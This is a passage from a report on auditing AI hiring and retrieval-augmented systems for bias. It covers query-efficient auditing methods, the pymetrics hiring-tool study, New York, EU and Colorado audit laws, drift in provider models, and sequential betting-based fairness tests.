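2. Train two small language models to imitate the system. Both must come close to its scores on the texts queried so far, but one makes the gap as large as possible and the other as small as possible. Their gaps are the upper and lower bounds.
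3. Find the texts on which the two imitations disagree most, and query the system on those.
4. Retrain both imitations with the new scores, and repeat until the bounds are close enough. The estimate is the midpoint.

For example, the first bounds on the gap might be 0.02 and 0.18. One imitation gives a biography a score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3. If the real system gives it 0.85, the second imitation has to change, and it may no longer produce such a small gap. The auditor would have learned much less from a biography that both imitations scored alike. Once the bounds reach 0.12 and 0.16, the estimate is 0.14, give or take 0.02.

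Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately biased and on GPT-4.1 mini, which predicted occupations from biographies. The table shows how many queries BAFA needed to bring the average error below a target, compared with ordinary sampling in proportion to group size.

| System | Target error | BAFA | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
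| Hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from the artificial case. The GPT-4.1 mini results are more realistic and still show a fivefold saving at the stricter target. But the true gaps in those results were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

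The bounds were also much less reliable for GPT-4.1 mini, containing the true gap in only 33% to 37% of checks, compared with at least 95% for the hate speech classifier. This was probably because the small imitations were too unlike GPT-4.1 mini. When the bounds missed, they were usually off by only about 0.01. Their reliability matters because a real auditor would have to use them to decide when to stop, whereas the researchers knew the true gap and could see when the error fell below the target.

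BAFA reduces the number of queries, but auditors still have to label the pool, and the repeated training takes a lot of computing power. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test it on a RAG system. The imitations receive only the input text, so they might not accurately predict scores that also depend on retrieved documents.

### Whether benchmark scores predict behavior in use

There is little evidence that the hiring assistant can be judged by its generator's score on a published benchmark, though this would take much less work. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three benchmark-style tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises. Using the benchmark-style tests to choose the least biased of seven models identified the least biased model on the realistic tasks no more often than choosing at random.

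Abdullah X also tested whether a model's associations predict its decisions. When models had to divide 100 points among levels of university or school prestige, seven of the eight gave significantly more points to the high-prestige levels for elite surnames than for common ones. The largest gap was 62 points, for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini scored applicants with elite and common surnames almost equally. Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the difference in decisions was 0.20.

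With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The measured correlation was also bound to look weak because nearly all the differences in decisions were close to zero, leaving little for the association to predict. The applicants' profiles contained clear evidence and explicit scoring weights, and on BBQ, clear evidence also limited the effect of stereotypes. The association might matter more when a recruiter asks for a general impression of a résumé with little detail.

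One reason for the mismatch may be that some tests can't distinguish knowing a stereotype from using it. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) makes this criticism of benchmarks built from templates. A model's general quality is also a poor guide to its bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 24 reward models, which score other models' replies during training, and found almost no correlation (−0.09) between their results on a standard quality benchmark and the size of their gender bias.

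A benchmark can still help an auditor decide which groups and subjects to test first, but it can't account for the company's own corpus and retriever.

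## Deployed hiring tools and the laws that require audits

A vendor's records can show how a hiring tool treated real applicants, which neither a benchmark nor invented résumés can do. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Overall, the tool recommended Black and white applicants at fairly similar rates, but some positions had large gaps. New York City requires audits of hiring tools, but its rules let auditors pool results from different jobs, which can hide such gaps.

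### How the pymetrics tool works

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from the gameplay of randomly chosen people in its database. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. About 58% of applications passed. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so few employers would have had time to look at those that didn't.

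The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each classifier before a client uses it. A gap can still arise if groups differ in how they play and the client's current employees play more like one group than another. The study didn't test this explanation.

The tool contains no language model and retrieves no documents, so the study is evidence about how to audit a deployed system but not about whether context makes a model more biased. The published reviews of New York's audits don't test the effect of retrieved documents either, so neither source shows how often the effects seen in RAG experiments occur in commercial AI search or RAG products. An outsider could audit a public AI search product by submitting matched questions and recording which sources it cites. To audit an employer's private system, the auditor would need logs of the documents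 retrieved for each applicant.

### Why pooled results hid the gaps

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The tool recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratios (each group's rate divided by the highest rate) were 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants.

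But the US guidelines behind the rule apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position, and counted adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883. These positions were unusually popular. The 82 received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and the 47 received 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

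Pooling can hide gaps completely if they run in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Selection for both jobs fails the four-fifths rule, but pooling the results shows equal selection rates. The warehouse tool favors Black applicants, which does not help Black applicants for the sales job.

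Cancellation probably explains only a small part of the pymetrics result, because just 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Dilution is a more likely explanation. Suppose ten jobs each have 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and the tool recommends 60 white applicants for each job. It recommends 30 Black applicants for one job and 57 for each of the other nine. The first job has an impact ratio of 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 543 ÷ 600, or about 0.90, as in the real data.

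The number of affected positions is uncertain. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 people reported theirs. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the harm for this reason, though applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't. Without the correction for multiple tests, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%.

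The results don't establish illegal discrimination. The four-fifths rule doesn't apply to the many applicants who lived outside the United States, and even under US law a low ratio is only a reason to investigate. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they couldn't tell whether a fairer tool would have served employers equally well.

### Rejection by every employer

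An audit of one employer would also miss applicants whom the tool rejects for every position they apply to. In the same data, 10% of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. At the tool's average rejection rate of about 42%, four independent decisions would all be rejections only 3% of the time. In a more careful comparison that used each position's actual rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues again found more people with no recommendations than independent decisions would produce. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

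One cause is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance can affect many applications. Different employers also shared 42 of the classifiers, so anyone who applied to two positions that used the same classifier got the same score twice. But few applicants did this, so most of the excess must have come from different classifiers that scored people similarly.

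To find out whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52. But people don't apply for every kind of job, so they also simulated applications to positions that had applicants in common with the ones each person had chosen. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

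Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' reliance on a single vendor. They compare it with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where total rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict. The comparison is limited because the invented résumés were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Separate employers who judged ability well would also tend to reject the same people. The data show that rejections clustered, but not how much less they would cluster if employers used different vendors.

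### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. An independent auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law does not require these calculations for age or disability.

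If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The result can differ greatly from a comparison at the employer's own cut-off. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, it selects about 11.8% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.70.

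The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without violating it. But the published figure could help someone sue the employer under other discrimination laws. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), such a lawsuit could cost far more than the penalty for not publishing, which is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Employers with poor results therefore have a reason to keep them private.

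### How employers decide whether the law applies

Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that a tool is outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers could buy the same software and have different obligations because one describes the score as the main factor and the other as one of several.

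The same test would apply to the hiring assistant in the earlier audit example. The company could argue that it needed no audit if its policy gave the assistant's recommendation no more weight than a recruiter's reading of the résumé. But the weight assigned by policy is a poor measure of influence, because people who make the final choice may still follow a biased system's advice, as they did in the University of Washington experiment.

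For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices that the law requires, each spending up to half an hour per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using the hiring tools it covers for jobs in New York City.

These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. A missing report could mean that an employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has an audit it chose not to publish. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Their sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

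The published results probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

### What the published audits leave out

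Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This percentage counts audits, while the earlier figure of nine out of 386 counts individual ratios. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits. The later sample was also much larger.

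The audits often have the same weakness as the pooled pymetrics analysis. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers and types of job, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Most of the audits (62%) didn't identify the position. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports about tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include results from the same analyses. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's own example calculation seems to combine all the data, and recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

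Auditors may use test data when there isn't enough historical data, and 16% of the reports did. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores can't show how the tool treats anyone. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and several audits had more applicants with unknown details than known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for each group:

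selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Suppose the tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, the most selected group's rate is 50%, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. The published impact ratio is 0.90. The group's true rate could be from 45 ÷ 150 = 30% to 95 ÷ 150 = 63%, so the true ratio could be from 0.60 to 1.27.

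Among audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all unknown applicants come from one group, which is unlikely. When Gerchick and colleagues instead divided them among groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. Even at that level, a published ratio above 0.8 offers limited reassurance.

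### Weak enforcement

The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations, which works badly because applicants often can't tell whether a tool screened them or whether the law covers it. The State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, staff misrouted 75% of them, and those calls never reached the department.

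The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same documents and found at least 17 potential cases. Those cases are unconfirmed, but the large gap suggests that the department's review was not careful. According to DLA Piper, the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

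Better enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits could still pool different jobs and leave out applicants of unknown race. Fixing those problems would require changing the rules.

### Europe's high-risk duties and the use of sensitive data

The EU AI Act treats recruitment and applicant-screening systems as high-risk by default. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, will have to set up practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights. New York's law puts the duty on employers, who often can't inspect the software they lease.

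The EU duties were set to begin in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July to postpone them, partly because technical standards and national oversight arrangements weren't ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products as safety components. The earlier date applies to a typical hiring tool.

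The amendment also added Article 4a, which lets companies use certain sensitive data to detect and correct bias. An auditor can't calculate a selection rate for Black applicants without knowing which applicants are Black. Matched résumés avoid this problem because the auditor invents the applicants, but they don't work for every tool. The pymetrics classifier receives only game results, so an auditor can't test it by changing the name on a résumé. Bommasani and colleagues needed to know the race of real applicants to find the gaps.

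EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The restricted categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows providers of high-risk systems to process this data for bias detection and correction if they meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
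- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the company applies strong security measures such as pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed the data.

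The ban on access by other parties may complicate independent audits. Read strictly, it would stop a provider from sending data on applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor, so the auditor might have to supply the method and let the provider run the calculation. Regulators or courts could be less strict with an auditor who works under the provider's instructions.

An earlier provision, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers (the organizations that use a system) and to other AI systems and models. This matters for RAG because a deployer often supplies the documents and can introduce a bias that the provider never saw. However, the extension "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so Article 4a allows a company whose system isn't high-risk to test it with sensitive data but doesn't require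 the company to do so.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that required companies to manage the risk of discrimination from high-risk AI systems and carry out impact assessments, which are written analyses of a system's likely effects. The law never took effect. It was due to start on June 30, 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The replacement is due to start on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

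Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the risk-management and impact-assessment duties and doesn't require a bias audit. It does require employers to tell applicants that they use automated technology in their decisions and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and have a person reconsider the decision, to the extent that this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not default to the system's output. Developers have to describe a system's known risks and limitations to the companies that use it.

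The law covers more uses than New York's. It applies to a tool if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the decision, even if other factors count for more. But it exempts tools that only summarize or organize information for a person, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A RAG system that summarizes applicants' files could therefore lose the exemption if its summaries contain such an inference. A summary that calls one candidate "a natural leader" and another "supportive" might influence a recruiter even without an explicit recommendation.

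Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a violation can be corrected, a company usually gets 60 days to do so before facing legal action, though the attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. This provision expires in 2030. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review.

Explaining individual decisions is a poor substitute for comparing groups. In the invented sales example, a rejected Black applicant could get an accurate explanation of her rejection without learning that the tool recommended 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black ones. But Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws still apply. If an automated decision breaks them, courts will divide fault between the developer and the employer, and a contract generally can't shift either company's share of the liability to the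 other. So both have a financial reason to test for gaps between groups, even though the new law doesn't require it.

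## Repeated audits of systems that change

Employers can rely on an audit under New York City's law for up to a year, even if the supplier changes the language model a week after the audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how stable audit results are over time by repeating the same audit three times in 13 months.

Facchini prompted each model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short start-up pitch, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each combination was tested 25 times, so testing one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls. The audit made 248,400 calls in all, to models from five providers,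 in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

On the original pitch, for a language-learning tool, founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs. In the last wave, Facchini tested six models on six pitches, and this premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Investors might have good reasons to value an elite degree, so the premium isn't necessarily unfair. Facchini chose it because it was large enough to track over time.

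### One model a year later

Of the four models in the first wave, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. The table shows its results on the original pitch, as differences in average investment measured in standard deviations. Each name origin is compared with white American names.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
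| Women, relative to men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Latinx | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

The elite premium fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and nearly all of the fall came from the comparison between Harvard and Utah. In 2025, the model gave founders of all five other origins more than it gave white American founders. A year later, only the Roma premium was clearly above zero.

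The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is fairly strong (p = 0.005), but the evidence for any single change is weaker. The fall in the elite premium is significant when each call is treated as a separate observation, but not when each of the 36 founder names is. The second test better indicates how the model would treat founders with other names. The origin results are especially fragile because each group had only six names, and no human raters had checked them.

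Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model. The prompts to GPT-4.1 were identical in both years, so they can't explain the different results. But outputs alone can't show whether OpenAI changed how the model ran or substituted another one, and the 2025 records don't identify the model used.

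In one documented case of product drift, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash since October 8, 2026. The old name still works, so a customer who doesn't read Google's list of changes could miss the substitution. Facchini also reviewed the terms and documentation of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice for the models in the study but gave three.

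### Different gaps in the replacement models

The next table compares the original models with their replacements. It shows how much more, on average, elite founders received, counting a rejection as zero.

| Provider | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Only the OpenAI models ran on the same day. The other comparisons are between runs a year apart, so the passage of time may explain part of the difference. After correction for all 36 comparisons in this part of the study, only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium was significant.

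DeepSeek's new model also favored elite founders differently from the old one. The gap in funding rates between the two groups rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts given to funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported a large improvement, even though the total gap had more than doubled.

### Whether bias persists while evidence expires

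Facchini argues that a whole class of models can share a bias because companies train them on similar data. Such a bias persists when one model replaces another. An audit result, however, describes one model on one date, and the provider can make it outdated by changing the model without telling the auditor. Facchini therefore recommends auditing whole classes of models and repeating audits when a model changes.

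An audit finding about the direction of a bias can stay true for longer than one about its size. GPT-4.1 favored founders from elite universities in both 2025 and 2026. But if a regulator had allowed a gap of up to €15,000, the model would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026.

The claim that bias persists is harder to generalize, because it rests on one investment task and on a preference that Facchini expected to find in every model. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two waves, although the prediction for the six pitches came before the data. The preference for women persisted, with positive estimates in all 16 runs, from 0.07 to 0.54 standard deviations. But GPT-4.1's preference for French names disappeared, so persistence depended on the attribute even within this study.

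Research on other tasks is also mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that gaps found in early models were absent from the newest ones in a short, direct test of pain assessment, but cautions that the same model families are biased in other tasks. *AfriStereo* (2025) found that models from 2023 and 2024 showed African stereotypes about as strongly as older models did, though it tested only small models.

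In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had 12 models invent 10,000 people each and measured how closely traits such as gender and ethnicity were linked to occupation, education, class and interests. On their scale, zero means no link and anything above 1 is very high. The average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. Because a bias can evidently fade and return, even an audit of a whole class of models can't establish that the next one is fair, though it can suggest what to look for.

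### The problem with testing every week

A company could test its system every week to catch such changes, but false alarms add up over repeated tests, just as they do over many comparisons in one audit. With 52 independent tests at the 5% level, a fair system has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Reusing old data makes the tests less independent, which lowers this figure but doesn't solve the problem. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as data arrive is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect.

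One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 52, which gives about 0.1% for each weekly test. This controls false alarms, but each test then needs much stronger evidence to detect a real gap. Sequential tests are usually more efficient because they combine evidence as it arrives and use a threshold designed for repeated checking.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe such a test as a game. A skeptic starts with $1 and bets on the system's next decisions about one man and one woman. After each pair,

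new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (result for the man − result for the woman)]

For a hiring assistant, the result is 1 if it invites the candidate and 0 if it rejects them. The skeptic chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the results. With λ at 0.2, the skeptic's wealth rises by 20% if the assistant invites only the man, falls by 20% if it invites only the woman, and stays the same if it invites both or neither.

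If the assistant invites men and women at equal rates, no betting strategy makes money on average. An auditor who raises an alarm when the skeptic's wealth reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks. If the assistant invites 40% of men and 30% of women, a skeptic who keeps λ at 0.2 will typically need about 275 pairs to reach $20. Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts λ automatically from past results.

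To allow a small gap, the skeptic subtracts the tolerance from each difference and splits the money between two games, one for each direction of bias. As in a single audit, a true gap close to the tolerance takes longer to detect.

The method also works when the model changes. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test detected the change while keeping false alarms within the limit. Ordinary tests on successive batches of data did not do both. But the betting test could miss a gap that closes again quickly, and an alarm doesn't show when the gap began.

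Restarting the test after each update would let false alarms accumulate again, because every restart has its own chance of one. A company that updates its documents weekly should let one test continue across the updates or divide the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

### A sequential test with a tolerance

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test that can also end with a finding of compliance. The system complies if the gap between two groups is at most 5 percentage points, and violates the limit if the gap is larger. After each query, the auditor finds the two selection rates that best explain the results under each hypothesis, and calculates

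Λ = ln(likelihood under the best violating rates ÷ likelihood under the best compliant rates)

The auditor reports a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, when the results are 16 times as likely under the violating rates as under the compliant rates. The auditor reports compliance if Λ falls to −1.56, when the results are nearly five times as likely under the compliant rates. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test cases run out, the audit is inconclusive.

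Suppose the hiring assistant has invited 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. The compliant pair of true invitation rates that best fits these results is about 37% for men and 32% for women. This gives a Λ of 1.4, so the audit continues. If the assistant keeps inviting 40% of men and 30% of women, the auditor can report a violation after about 1,000 applicants of each gender.

The researchers tried the method on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They compared an auditor who sees only a model's decisions with one who also sees its scores or logits (the raw numbers behind the scores). The table gives the average number of queries for two models that violated statistical parity.

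| True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |

More access reduced the number of queries here, but not reliably in tests of equal opportunity. With a gap of 7.5 points, 80% of the decision-only audits were inconclusive, and access to scores or logits didn't consistently help. An audit of scores also measures something slightly different from an audit of decisions, because men could have higher average scores than women even if equal shares of both were above the cut-off.

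Stopping early made the audits less reliable. For the 9.2-point gap, the decision-only auditor found the violation in 15 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 when it used the full 4,000 queries. For one compliant model, 2 of 20 runs ended in a false finding of violation. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim an exact limit on such errors, and they assume that the model stays fixed. Their test is therefore better suited to checking a system after a known change, while betting-based tests are better suited to monitoring it continuously.

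Neither test shows which job or subgroup is most affected. Auditors usually look for this by choosing new cases based on earlier results, which invalidates an ordinary significance test. Zhou and colleagues extend betting to this kind of search, and in some experiments 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. Their method looks for any sufficiently large subgroup on which the system performs below a set standard. A pass is convincing only if the auditor's search would have found such a subgroup if one existed.

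### When to test again

In a system that retrieves documents, parts other than the model can also change. The table lists possible reasons to test the system again and the evidence for each.

| Change | Why it matters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | More stereotyped documents led to more biased answers | Experiments for large changes, inference for small ones |
| Index and ranking settings | The number and order of documents affected answers | Experiments for number and order, inference for passage length or a rebuilt index |
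| Embedder | Different embedders changed whom the answers named | Experiments |
| Prompt | One added sentence could reverse a model's preference | Experiments |
| Model | Replacement models had different gaps | Facchini's audit |
| Applicants or questions | New cases may expose a gap that the old ones didn't | Inference |

The experiments show that these changes can affect bias. However, no published study appears to have examined whether testing a RAG system after each change catches more problems than testing it on a fixed schedule.

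A company controls its own corpus and prompt but may not know when a provider changes the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggested that the service had changed. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, a little over one per service per year. Most of these changes probably didn't affect fairness, so a shift is a reason to run a fairness test rather than evidence of bias.

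Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large platform revealed these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without them by finding prompts for which two replies are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model can then alter how often each reply appears. They give examples of changes that customers might want to detect. In 2025, three unplanned changes to Grok's instructions reached users of X, and faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found the cause.

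A monitoring routine for the hiring assistant could combine these methods:

1. For each decision, record the versions of the model, prompt and embedder, and the documents retrieved.
2. Check daily for unannounced changes to the model.
3. After a change to the corpus, index or embedder, repeat a set of saved searches. If they return the same text in the same order, the change hasn't affected what the generator receives in those cases.
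4. If the text differs, or the prompt or model has changed, run matched résumés through the whole system. Compare both invitation rates and scores, since a bias can move from one to the other.
5. Keep a betting test running on decisions about real applicants.
6. Carry out a full audit at least once a year with some new test cases, to catch gradual changes that set off none of the triggers.

Before switching to a new model, the company should test the old and new versions on the same day. Facchini could do this only for OpenAI's models. Once a provider shuts down the old model, nobody can repeat the original test.

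The last two steps are needed because a system that passed earlier tests may later be unfair. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of monitoring during use, explains that a company can monitor a finite series of outcomes without assuming anything about how conditions will change, but can't monitor an endless series without such assumptions.

### Cost, privacy and who should pay

Detecting a change is much cheaper than measuring its effect on fairness. The hourly "x" test would cost about $0.14 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices the researchers used, compared with $146 to $332 for two other detection methods. At the same prices, one of Facchini's 5,400-call runs would cost roughly $5. Adding 5,000 tokens of retrieved text to every prompt would raise this to about $85, which most companies could afford after every major change. Staff time is likely to cost more, because someone has to write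 realistic cases, judge which applicants are qualified and investigate alarms.

Monitoring real decisions, unlike testing matched résumés, requires data on each applicant's group. Hartmann and colleagues warn that extensive audits can conflict with the European rule that organizations should collect no more personal data than they need. A betting test needs only its current wealth and a few totals to continue, so a company could delete the group information after each update. But then nobody could check the calculation later or look for a gap in a smaller subgroup.

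Few of the sources discuss who should pay. One reasonable rule is that whoever makes a change pays for the tests it requires. A model provider could run a standard set of fairness tests once and share the results with all its customers, which would be cheaper than having each customer repeat them. The provider should also state in every response which model produced it, as Facchini recommends. But a provider can't test an employer's private documents, so the employer should pay for tests of its own corpus, prompt and retriever.

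Under this rule, companies would still pay their auditors. They could also decline to publish an audit, as some employers in New York did, and frequent testing would give them more results to choose from. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep a record of every test, including those they stopped early. For small employers, the fixed cost of designing the tests may be the main obstacle, and a shared set of résumés and software would help more than cheaper model calls.
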